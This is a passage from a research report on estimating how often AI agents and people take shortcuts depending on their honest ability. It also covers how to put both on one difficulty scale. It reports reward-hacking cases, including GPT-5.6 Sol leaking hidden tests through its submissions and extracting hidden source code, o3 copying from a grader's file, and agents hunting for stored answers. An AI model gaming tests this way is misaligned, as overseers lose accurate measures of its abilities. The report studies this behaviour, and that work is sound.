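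The same idea works for shortcuts if the two conditions are a task with its shortcut available and the same task without it. Each attempt then belongs to a stratum defined by how it would end in each condition.

### An estimator for the two conditional rates

The estimator below was derived from this idea for this report and is not a published method. It needs two sets of attempts by the same worker at the same tasks, with the same instructions and limits. In *closed-shortcut runs*, the researcher removes the known shortcuts, so the share that succeed is an estimate of p. *Open runs* leave the shortcuts in place and can end in honest success, a shortcut or honest failure. The shares of open runs that end in these three ways are h, c and f respectively, so h + c + f = 1.

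An attempt is able if it would succeed with the shortcut closed, and unable if it would fail. Even on a single task, a worker with a p of 50% makes able attempts only half the time. The main assumption is that leaving the shortcut open changes neither effort nor ability. Under this assumption, an able attempt with the shortcut open ends in either honest success or a shortcut, and an unable attempt ends in either honest failure or a shortcut.

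Suppose p = 0.50, h = 0.45, c = 0.35 and f = 0.20. Under the assumption, only one division of the open runs fits these figures:

| | Honest success | Shortcut | Honest failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able attempts | 45% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Unable attempts | 0% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| All open runs | 45% | 35% | 20% | 100% |

All the honest successes are able attempts. Able attempts make up 50% of the total, so the remaining 5% must have ended in shortcuts. By the same reasoning, the unable attempts that did not end in honest failure, 30% of the total, also ended in shortcuts. In general:

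shortcut rate among able attempts = (p − h) / p

shortcut rate among unable attempts = (1 − p − f) / (1 − p) = 1 − f / (1 − p)

For this worker, the rates are 0.05/0.50 = 10% and 0.30/0.50 = 60%. These are a and b in the formula for the overall rate, and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% equals the observed 35%.

Trial statisticians use similar logic when they assume that a treatment never shortens life. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains that anyone who survives without the treatment would then also have survived with it. Anyone who dies despite the treatment would have died without it too. The other patients are a mixture of types, as are the runs with shortcuts here.

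The estimates need many runs. With 100 open and 100 closed runs, the 10% has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points and the 60% about 18. Reducing the margin on the 10% to 5 points would take roughly 2,800 runs of each kind. Researchers can pool runs from many tasks to reach that number if both kinds of run cover the tasks in the same proportions. The result is an average over those tasks.

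### How the assumptions can fail

An available shortcut can distract a worker from the task. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs, 314 of which contained reward hacking. In those runs, agents began looking for weaknesses early, but the median first attempt to exploit one came 60% of the way through. An agent that searches, finds nothing usable and runs out of time may fail a task it would otherwise have solved. If such attempts made up 3 of the 20 percentage points of honest failure in the example, the true shortcut rates would be 4% among able attempts and 66% among unable ones, rather than 10% and 60%.

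An open shortcut can also help with honest work. An agent might learn from the test file what the task description left out, and then write a real solution. If 3 of the 45 points of honest success depended on such help, the true rates would be 16% and 54%. Distraction and help bias the estimates in opposite directions, so only the difference between the two effects changes the result.

Closing a shortcut may change the task itself. Thaman's tightened environment restricted access to files, but it also checked each step explicitly and imposed stricter rules on the output format. An agent that did sound work in a slightly wrong format could pass the original version and fail the closed one, which would make p too low. If some shortcuts remained open, as a few did in Thaman's environment, p would be too high. *BenchShield* describes a recurring weakness missing from its list of known types,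 in which the checker loads the agent's file in a way that lets the agent's code run during grading.

Small errors in p greatly change the estimated shortcut rate on attempts where the worker could have solved the task honestly. If the measured p were 46% or 54% instead of 50%, that estimate would be 2% or 17%, while the estimate for attempts where honest work would fail would stay between 57% and 63%. The second estimate is therefore more reliable for this worker, and it is also more useful for comparing people and agents.

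The shares of open runs also depend on how researchers classify them. *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses a language model to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 counts as an attempt, which includes looking for solution files even if this did not affect the result. A score of 0.85 counts as an exploit, and an exploit that also earns the reward counts as successful. Only successful exploits clearly meet the definition of a shortcut used here. A run with a failed exploit would therefore count as an honest failure, even though it was hardly honest and might have succeeded without attempting the exploit. It is better to give these runs their own category and calculate the rates with and without them. A shortcut that the judge misses usually counts as an honest success, which makes the measured rate among able attempts too low.

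Researchers can partly test the main assumption. If it holds, h can't be larger than p, and f can't be larger than 1 − p, except by chance. *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect* (2018) includes a similar check for drug trials, with the warning that passing it does not prove the assumption. In the example, any p between 45% and 80% would pass.

*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects to principal strata more generally because they describe an unknown subset of people, and identifying that subset requires assumptions that no real experiment can refute. In Rubin's example, an analyst who wrongly assumed that the treatment never killed anyone would conclude that its effect on people who would survive with or without it was between −150 and 0, when the true effect is +200. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asks whether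 strata are a goal or only a tool. They are the goal here because the question is how often workers take shortcuts when honest work would fail.

The objection is weaker for agents than for patients because a researcher can restart an agent from a saved point. Suppose the researcher restarts each run from just before its first shortcut, with the shortcut removed. In the example, 5 of the 35 percentage points of shortcuts came from able attempts, so about 14% of the restarted runs should succeed honestly. A result of 40% would show that an assumption was wrong. The check is imperfect because the agent may already have wasted much of its time, and its notes may contain a plan to use the shortcut.

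Restarting measures ability from the saved point, which can be very different from p for the whole task. In one of Roth and colleagues' Wordle games, Gemini 3.1 Pro had one guess left and listed nine words that still fitted. It decided not to use the bug in the source code because that would break the rules, but looked into where the game stored the secret word. By then, its chance of winning honestly was about 11% if the nine words were equally likely, whatever its chance had been at the start. Comparisons with people should use p for the whole task, because people's records seldom show when they began to cheat.

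### What published totals leave open

Thaman's totals give almost everything the estimator needs. The 82.8% success rate in the tightened environment can serve as p if we ignore the few remaining shortcuts. In the original environment, 83.2% of runs succeeded and 6.5% contained a shortcut. A run could do both, as when o3 copied from the grader's file, but the published totals don't show how many did.

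If every run with a shortcut produced correct output, h would be 76.7% and f would be 16.8%. The shortcut rate would then be about 7% among able attempts and 2% among unable ones. If hardly any of those runs produced correct output, the rate would be about 0% among able attempts and 38% among unable ones. We therefore can't tell from the totals whether agents take shortcuts mostly when they could have done the work or only when they couldn't.

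*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that researchers reporting reward hacking state how they identified exploits, how many runs they used, and whether the behaviour persists when the loophole is closed. Evaluators should also publish the success rate with the loophole closed and, for runs with it open, a count by both correctness and shortcut use. Publishing these figures would have removed most of the uncertainty here with almost no extra effort.

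### Why leaving out runs with shortcuts misleads

An easier way to estimate honest ability is to discard every run with a shortcut and calculate the success rate in the rest. In the example, this gives 0.45/0.65, or 69%, although the worker's true p is 50%. The estimate is too high because most of the discarded runs would have failed without the shortcut. The error is like the one in Rubin's comparison of survivors.

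The method gives the right answer only if the worker takes shortcuts equally often on able and unable attempts. When shortcuts are more common on unable attempts, it overstates ability, and the overstatement grows as the worker cheats more on them. Suppose another agent has a p of 40%, and takes shortcuts on 10% of able attempts and 80% of unable ones. Of all its attempts, 36% are honest successes and 12% are honest failures, so its apparent ability is 36/48, or 75%. It would look more capable than the agent in the earlier example, though it is less capable and more inclined to cheat.

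Roth and colleagues report a figure of this kind, which they call the hack-free win rate. They define it as the probability that an agent wins a game given that it did not hack, and describe it as a measure of the agent's ability to solve the task without hacking. It is h/(h + f), not p. These are the results for four models on games with a hidden answer file:

| Model | Sets of three games with a hack | Hack-free win rate | Possible range of p |
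|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 73% | 72–73% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 74% | 52–82% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 66% | 29–85% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The low end of each range assumes that the agent would have lost every game in which it hacked, and the high end assumes that it would have won them all. Roth and colleagues count hacks over sets of three consecutive games, so the ranges also assume that every game in an affected set contained a hack. This assumption gives the widest possible ranges, but perhaps only slightly wider than counts for individual games would give, because in a separate experiment with ten consecutive games of Wordle, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. The ranges don't include sampling error.

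o3 has the highest hack-free win rate of the four, but its honest ability could be well below Claude Sonnet 4.6's or somewhat above it. It is probably below 74%, since most models in the same study hacked more often on harder games. The paper's choice of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the best combinations of few hacks and many wins would probably survive a correction, because both have low overall hack rates and the correction would mostly lower the scores of other models. Roth and colleagues could also easily measure p by running the same games without the answer file and the bug.

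### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, the result depended largely on how shortcuts were treated. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

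| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that none of them could have succeeded honestly, which would put p at 45% in the invented example. Counting them as successes assumes that all of them could have, which would put p at 80%. Discarding them assumes that, without cheating, they would have succeeded as often as the model's other runs at the same task, which would put p at 69%. If cheating did not change how the other runs went, the true horizon probably lies between 11.3 hours and the figure of over 270 hours, which is more than 24 times as long.

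Discarding runs was especially damaging here because it left no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon, so the 71-hour estimate relied on extrapolation from shorter ones. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard method puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The method sensibly gives a model no credit for cheating, but it produces a low estimate of what the model could do honestly. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know how high the true figure might be.

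METR could remove the hidden source code, limit what intermediate submissions reveal, and run the affected tasks again. This would directly test whether GPT-5.6 Sol could solve them honestly. Each fix would take work, and the model might find another weakness, but METR would need to fix only the tasks on which the model cheated. METR instead concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond existing models on software and research tasks.

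### Predicting ability for people

Researchers who study people have to rely on evidence other than repeated attempts much more often than those who study AI agents, because a person can't repeat a task afresh. They can't tell from a programmer's single attempt whether her chance of solving the task honestly was 20% or 80%.

The estimator still works for groups. A researcher could randomly assign 100 programmers to the open version of a task and another 100 to the closed version, and each would need to attempt it only once. The estimate of p would come from the closed group, and the three shares would come from the open group. These rates would be group averages, so they would not show which of the 35 people who took a shortcut could have succeeded without it, or how any one person's shortcut rate changes with p.

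People may also respond to the closed version more strongly than agents do. In an office, closing a shortcut often means having a supervisor check the work. Some employees work harder when watched, while others become anxious and do worse, so p measured under supervision may differ from p without it. Quietly removing an answer file would avoid this problem, but most workplace shortcuts, such as signing for an inspection that never happened, can't be removed that way.

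To compare a person with an agent of similar ability, a researcher therefore has to predict each person's p. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the principal score, which is the probability that someone belongs to a stratum given characteristics measured beforehand. In a study of shortcuts, it would be the chance that someone solves the task honestly, predicted from characteristics such as experience and results on earlier supervised tasks. The researcher could fit a model to people who did the closed version and use it to predict p for those who did the open one.

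Rubin adds patients' quality of life before treatment to his invented example. This differs clearly enough between the four types to recover the correct effect of +200. Measurements taken after treatment begins don't help in the same way, because the treatment may have changed them. The measure of ability in the maze tournament had this weakness.

Predictions also have to be sharp. The usual method assumes that, among people with the same predicted p, those who would have succeeded and those who would have failed take shortcuts equally often. Statisticians call this principal ignorability. It is unlikely to hold for shortcuts, because two people with a predicted p of 50% may have very different days, and the one who gets stuck has more reason to cheat. The table shows how much this matters if the true rates are 10% among able attempts and 60% among unable ones, and half the group has each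 of the predicted values:

| Predicted p in the two halves of the group | Estimated rate, able attempts | Estimated rate, unable attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 80% and 20% | 26% | 44% |
| 95% and 5% | 15% | 55% |
| True rates | 10% | 60% |

The predictions are correct on average in all three cases. When they don't distinguish between people, the effect of inability disappears from the results. Even with predictions of 80% and 20%, the measured gap between the rates is only 18 percentage points, while the true gap is 50. A study that used weak predictions for people and runs with the shortcut closed for agents could conclude that inability affects people less, when it had only measured people's ability less accurately.

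In *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, Ding and Lu (2016) describe the ignorability assumption as crucial but untestable, and propose calculating how the results change as it fails by different amounts. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) develops bounds for cases in which an unmeasured factor affects both a person's stratum and the outcome. In a study of shortcuts, that factor might be tiredness or a misunderstood instruction. Bounds may be wide, but they represent the uncertainty better than a single rate based on an assumption that is probably false.

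Where possible, researchers should combine the methods by estimating the average rates from a random closed group and using predictions only to sort people by ability. The predictions also depend on task difficulty, so a person's results on earlier tasks are informative only if researchers can place those tasks and the new one on the same difficulty scale.

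## Putting people and agents on one scale of task difficulty

To predict p for a task that a worker has never tried, researchers need a measure of difficulty that covers both that task and the ones the worker has done. To predict agents' results from people's, or the reverse, they also need the measure to mean the same thing for both. The measure could be the time a skilled person needs, a difficulty score calculated from who passes and who fails, or ratings of the abilities a task requires. All three work less well when people and agents find different things hard.

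### Human completion time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method of rating a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. The 170 tasks included picking a shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades, which takes eight hours. For most of the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same software environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the others.

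A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If two people take two and three hours, the task's length is the square root of 2 × 3, or about 2.4 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would.

Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR excludes failed attempts from the calculation. Many people failed for reasons that would not apply to an agent, such as boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme also gave them a reason to guess quickly or give up early, so that they could move on to a task with better expected earnings. But excluding failures makes hard tasks look shorter. If a third person had worked for six hours without finishing, counting their time as at least six hours would raise the geometric mean from 2.4 hours to at least 3.3. Fewer than half of the attempts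 at many of the longest tasks succeeded, so Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in the lengths of those tasks.

Many long tasks have no measured human time. When METR (2026) released a larger suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers had estimated the rest. METR (2026) later compared such estimates with measured times where it had both, and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length. The same share of times from single successful attempts by human baseliners fell within a factor of about three.

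### From task length to an agent's chance of success

METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two lowers the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from two hours to four.

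Two published horizons determine the whole curve. In late 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80% success, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, with t = 27 and h = 289, so β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 0.585. For a one-hour task, (60/289)^0.585 is 0.40, so the chance of success is 1/1.40, or about 71%.

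That example is out of date because the larger suite raised the model's 50% horizon to 320 minutes, and in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves too flat. After the correction, METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. The same post implies an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, so Claude Opus 4.6 had about an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task.

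These curves are fairly flat, so errors in task length have a limited effect on the predicted chance of success. On the older curve, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 43% chance of completing a task estimated at eight hours. If that estimate were wrong by a factor of four, the chance would be 63% for a true length of two hours or 25% for 32 hours. That is too imprecise for matching tasks closely, but good enough to separate tasks the agent can usually do from tasks it usually can't.

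A bigger problem is that the curve averages over many tasks, whereas p describes a single task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5's average success rate is around 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeds on about a third of these tasks, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Assigning p = 50% to all of them would be badly wrong for about two-thirds of them. Running the agent several times on each task, with the shortcuts closed, avoids this error.

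The curve also depends on choices that have little to do with the task itself. Agents occasionally fail very short tasks, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. Changing the task suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut an early GPT-4's from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. For some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the way evaluators score cheating affects the result even more.

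### From task length to a person's chance of success

METR bases a task's length only on the people who succeeded, so a length of two hours doesn't mean that anyone can do the task in two hours. To find a person's p, we also need to know the time limit and the share of people who would ever finish.

METR's data on repeated attempts make a rough conversion possible. In METR's model, the logarithms of successful times follow a bell curve around the logarithm of the task's true length, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Suppose the true length is two hours and 70% of the people in question would finish eventually. The 70% is an invention. The chance that a randomly chosen person finishes within the limit is then:

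| Time limit | Would finish in time, among those able to finish | p for a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19% | 13% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 57% |
| 8 hours | 96% | 67% |

The p for the same task therefore ranges from 13% to 67%, depending on the limit. The calculation assumes that times vary in the same way for every task, and that people who would finish slowly don't give up first. METR's baseliners often gave up, so its times may understate how many people would finish slowly.

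The share of people who would ever finish is the least reliable number in the calculation. Kwa and colleagues fitted their curve to the baseliners' own successes and failures and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, and many left early to earn more elsewhere. If a person had a good reason to persist, their p on METR's tasks might be much higher than the observed success rate.

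A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how much depends on that human curve. It estimates the task length at which an agent stops being more reliable than the baseliners. This was about 4.5 hours for GPT-5 and 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5, though the post warns against taking the second figure seriously. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, as the post then assumes, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes. We therefore can't tell from these data whether a skilled person or Claude Opus 4.5 had the higher p on a task of a few hours.

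METR designed its baselines to time successful attempts at a reasonable cost, and they do that fairly well. A study of shortcuts also needs data on failures. It should record every attempt, with the time spent and the reason for stopping, and pay people enough to keep working until the time limit. It should have several people attempt each task, drawn from the same kind of workers whose shortcut rate is being compared with the agents' rate. It should also record attempts that broke the rules as a separate category. METR excluded some baselines because the person had used prohibited AI tools, which is sensible when timing a task but removes the behaviour that a shortcut study is meant to measure.

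### Item response theory

Educational testers have long had a way to measure difficulty without a clock. Item response theory (IRT) estimates how hard a question is from who gets it right. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A worker has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals the worker's ability. The chance falls to 27% if the task is one unit harder and rises to 95% if it is three units easier.

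A program takes a table of passes and failures and adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the formula's predictions fit the table as well as possible. Test-takers don't all have to attempt the same tasks. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares AI models with children on cognitive tests, fits the Rasch model to the children's answers because older children see harder questions. Raw percentages would understate the ability of a ten-year-old who was given fraction questions that a six-year-old never saw.

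A common extension adds a number for each task, called discrimination, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. METR's curve is related to this model. Kwa and colleagues explain that they replace the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human time and use a slope for each agent instead of each task. METR can therefore calculate one agent's horizon without data from any other agent, whereas in IRT an agent's score can shift when other test-takers are added to the data.

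IRT scales have no natural zero, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. In models with a discrimination parameter, multiplying every ability and difficulty by a positive constant also leaves them unchanged if the discriminations are divided by the same constant. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe how researchers have to fix an origin and a unit before they can interpret the numbers. If one team fits people's results and another fits agents', an ability of 2 on one scale can't be compared with an ability of 2 on the other.

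Tasks that both groups have attempted can link the two scales. For example, three shared tasks might have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the people's scale, and 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on the agents' scale. Subtracting 1.5 from every value on the agents' scale aligns the two scales. An agent with an ability of 2 then has an ability of 0.5 on the people's scale, and researchers can predict its success on a task that only people have tried.

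A fourth shared task might have a difficulty of −0.5 for people and 3 for agents. After the subtraction, its difficulty for agents is 1.5, two units higher than for people. A person with an ability of 0.5 has a 73% chance of succeeding at it, while an agent with the same ability has a 27% chance. No single difficulty is right for both groups, which testers call differential item functioning.

If only a few tasks behave like this, researchers can give them a separate difficulty for each group and use the others for the link, but they have to decide which tasks to trust. If they used all four tasks, the average shift would be 2 instead of 1.5, and the agent's estimated ability would drop from 0.5 to 0. They can't make this decision from the data alone, because agents that find every task 1.5 units harder produce exactly the same table as agents that are 1.5 units less able.

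Such tasks can be common even when the test-takers are all language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in English and six other languages. Difficulty differed significantly from the English version for 21% of the questions in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. People and agents differ in more ways than two translations of a question do, so there is little reason to assume, without checking, that task difficulty will match more closely between them.

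Several groups have nevertheless analyzed people and AI systems together. Takayama and Shimizu cite examples from 2016 to 2026, including a 2024 study by Gor and colleagues of 155 people and about 70 AI systems. Their method combines models whose answer probabilities are available with models that give only a final answer. They tested it on language models and note that it assumes a question has the same difficulty and discrimination for every group of test-takers.

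The main obstacle to using IRT on long agent tasks is the shortage of test-takers. Quiz questions are quick to answer, but few tasks that take several hours have more than a handful of human attempts. Suppose three people of known ability try a task, each with about a 50% chance of success. The margin of error on the task's difficulty is then roughly 2.3 units, so the data would fit a chance of success anywhere from 9% to 91%. With 100 people, the range would be about 40% to 60%. Running one AI model 100 times gives a precise figure for that model, but as Takayama and Shimizu stress, it does not supply 100 independent test-takers.

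Difficulty estimates also depend on who the test-takers are. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fitted the Rasch model using only language models as test-takers, which is a reasonable way to rank tasks by how hard they are for models. Using such a ranking to predict people's success would assume that the same tasks are hard for both groups.

### Rating what a task demands

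Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object mainly to that dependence on the test-takers in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They propose describing a task by what it requires, before anyone attempts it. Their 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a task is. Each scale runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above, and has a written guide with examples. A logic puzzle about which As are Es might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

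A language model applies the guides, which makes the method practical for large collections. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 test questions on all 18 scales, giving 289,944 ratings. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and worked out the level each model could handle on each scale. They call a model's set of levels its ability profile. Unlike an IRT score, this profile does not change when other models are added to the study.

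Comparing a system's ability profile with a task's demand profile predicts whether the system will succeed. In an illustration with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the system reaches only level 2. Its surplus on the third scale doesn't help. Comparing averages would hide this, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

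This comparison predicts only success or failure. Zhou and colleagues get a probability by training a separate statistical model to predict from the ratings whether a given system will succeed. They report that it beats predictors that work directly from the text of the question, especially on new kinds of task. A study of shortcuts could train one such model for an agent and another for people, and use both to predict p on the same new task.

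This method might suit comparisons with people better than the other two methods, because it allows each group its own strengths. Zhou and colleagues chose abilities meant to make sense for both people and machines, but they illustrated the method with language models. Profiling people would require them to answer a good sample of the same questions. Most of the questions also have short answers. Work that lasts hours depends on things like noticing a mistake made 50 steps earlier, which a rating of the instructions alone may miss.

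It is also hard to rate the difficulty of a large amount of easy work. Ten additions take no more arithmetic skill than one, but if a worker gets each right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 60%. Zhou and colleagues handle this with a scale called volume. METR avoids the problem by counting only work that can't easily be split up, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Neither approach alone would describe the Army commanders' training year very well, because most of its parts were easy but completing all of them was impossible.

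The ratings could also be wrong. *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of the scales to pick small samples of test questions, has GPT-4o assign every level. A language model might rate tasks by how hard they are for people, since people wrote most of its training data. Before relying on the ratings, researchers should check that they predict success for people and, separately, for agents.

### When one number is not enough

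Length and Rasch difficulty both reduce a task's difficulty to a single number. That works if everyone finds the same tasks hard, which is often a fair approximation within software work. Kwa and colleagues found that their models' average success rate fell steadily as the time people needed for a task rose, with length explaining about 83% of the variation. The models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

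The approximation does not hold across different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software. According to METR's later summary (2026), horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If we apply that ratio to the Claude Opus 4.5 curve and assume the same slope, the model has a 79% chance of completing a 30-minute software task and a 20% to 30% chance of completing a 30-minute visual one, although an office worker might find the two equally easy.

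A difficulty scale based on how long people take can also fail within one code base. Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from METR's own software to its maintainers, outside contractors and agents. Two of them each took a maintainer five minutes, so a scale based on maintainers' time would have given them the same difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, fully solved one in all five attempts but scored zero on the other in all eleven. The second problem only required simple comments in ten files, and current models would surely do better.

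The time these problems took also depended heavily on who worked on them. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, largely because they did not know the code or its tools. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On the Claude Opus 4.5 curve, those times would predict success rates of 91% and 68%. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors' times fitted the agents' results better. This makes sense, since agents usually start without background knowledge too. But if the people in a comparison are experienced employees, task lengths based on contractors' times will make the tasks look much harder than they are for them.

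Estimates can be wrong in the same way. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators guessed how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes.

Tools and instructions matter in the same way. People attempting METR's AI research tasks could use AI assistants, while METR discarded attempts at its other tasks if people used disallowed AI tools. So an eight-hour task in one group is not equivalent to an eight-hour task in the other. METR also defined length differently for the research tasks. It told people to get the best score they could in eight hours and set the pass mark at their average score, so a typical person would pass roughly half the time whatever the task was.

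Some of the difficulty that task length misses can be measured. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 "messy" features of real work, such as a surrounding system that changes by itself or a supply that runs out. Each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would predict. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and never more than 8. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so predicting p for that kind of work from METR's suite would be guesswork.

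A researcher could start by giving each task a single difficulty rating, then test how well it predicts performance. If agents do much better or worse than predicted on some kind of task, such as visual work or work in unfamiliar code, that kind needs its own scale. People need the same test because their strengths are uneven too. For example, a tax accountant and a database engineer would find different spreadsheets hard.

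### Matching relative difficulty without a common scale

Comparing shortcut rates at the same p does not always require a common scale. In the Rasch formula, p depends only on the gap between difficulty and ability, so adding 100 to the difficulty of every accounting task and to the ability of every accountant leaves every p unchanged. Researchers can therefore know an accountant's p on a tax return and an agent's p on a software repair without knowing which task is harder.

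*The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses a related property. It tests language models on the same questions in several languages and assumes that translation does not change a question's difficulty. Subtracting a model's log-odds of success in one language from its log-odds in another then cancels the difficulty and leaves the difference in ability. The equivalent assumption, that a task is equally difficult for people and agents, is doubtful, but matching on p does not need it because it makes no claim about which group is more able.

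Suppose a group of accountants correctly completes a certain type of tax return within the deadline 30% of the time in supervised tests, and an agent completes a certain type of repair 30% of the time in closed-shortcut runs. Researchers can then compare how often each takes a shortcut on those tasks when one is available. They still have to consider whether the shortcuts were equally easy to find, and they can't conclude that the accountants would also complete 30% of the repairs.

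Tasks need to be matched on p itself rather than on distance along a scale, because the slopes can differ. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with Claude Opus 4.5's slope of 0.585 has a 31% chance of success. A worker with a slope of 1 has a 20% chance on a task four times as long as their own horizon.

This approach works only where researchers have evidence of p for each group on its own tasks. For an agent, they can get it from repeated runs. For people, they need supervised attempts, or predictions checked against such attempts. If the predictions are accurate, people should succeed about 30% of the time on tasks where their predicted chance is 30%. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because the 50% prediction for GPT-5 would pass it on average while being wrong for most individual tasks.

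When one group has no results on a task, researchers have to infer the task's difficulty for that group from the other group's results, which requires a common scale. For example, agents have run METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more many times, but METR has no measured human times for 26 of them. A task's estimated length gives some idea of how long a successful person would take, but almost no idea of how many people would succeed. Until more people attempt such tasks, any match between people and agents on them will rest mostly on assumptions.

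People and agents are easiest to match on impossible tasks, where p is zero for every worker. If programmers attempted Zhong and colleagues' contradictory coding tasks, they would have exactly the same p as the agents, and no scale of difficulty would be needed. But the results would apply only to defective tasks, not to sound tasks that are too hard.

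## Exit options for workers and agents

A programmer given tests that contradict the task description would probably ask someone which to follow, but an agent in a typical evaluation has nobody to ask. Comparing people and agents with the same p can therefore still be unfair if people have an accepted way to stop without completing the task and agents don't.

### What each way out costs

Take the analyst who needs growth rates for forty companies, and suppose the database has no figures for ten of them. She has several honest ways to respond:

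| What she can do | What it may cost her | The agent's position in a typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager where to find the figures | A delay, and perhaps looking unprepared | Nobody answers |
| Renegotiate, offering thirty companies now and ten later | Some goodwill | The task and the limits are fixed |
| Report a fault in the database | Time to document it, and possible blame | It can write a note, but the scoring program ignores it |
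| Hand the work to a colleague with better sources | Credit for the work | There is no colleague |
| Hand in thirty rows and admit the gap | A worse review or a lost bonus | This scores as failure |
| Quit | Her income | This scores as failure |

The consequences of honesty vary a great deal between jobs. Students in the word game gave up $2 by admitting they had fallen short, whereas some staff in the veterans' clinics reported being reprimanded for refusing to alter dates.

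Tests of agents tend to penalize all exits equally. In the main experiments by Zhong and colleagues, agents had to complete a fixed number of turns. The strict instructions were to stop if the tests contradicted the description, but an agent could not end the run by stopping. Ordinary pass-or-fail scoring has a similar effect. A correct report that the task is broken scores zero, the same as a careless wrong answer, while a shortcut that passes the tests counts as a success.

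### Giving agents a way to stop

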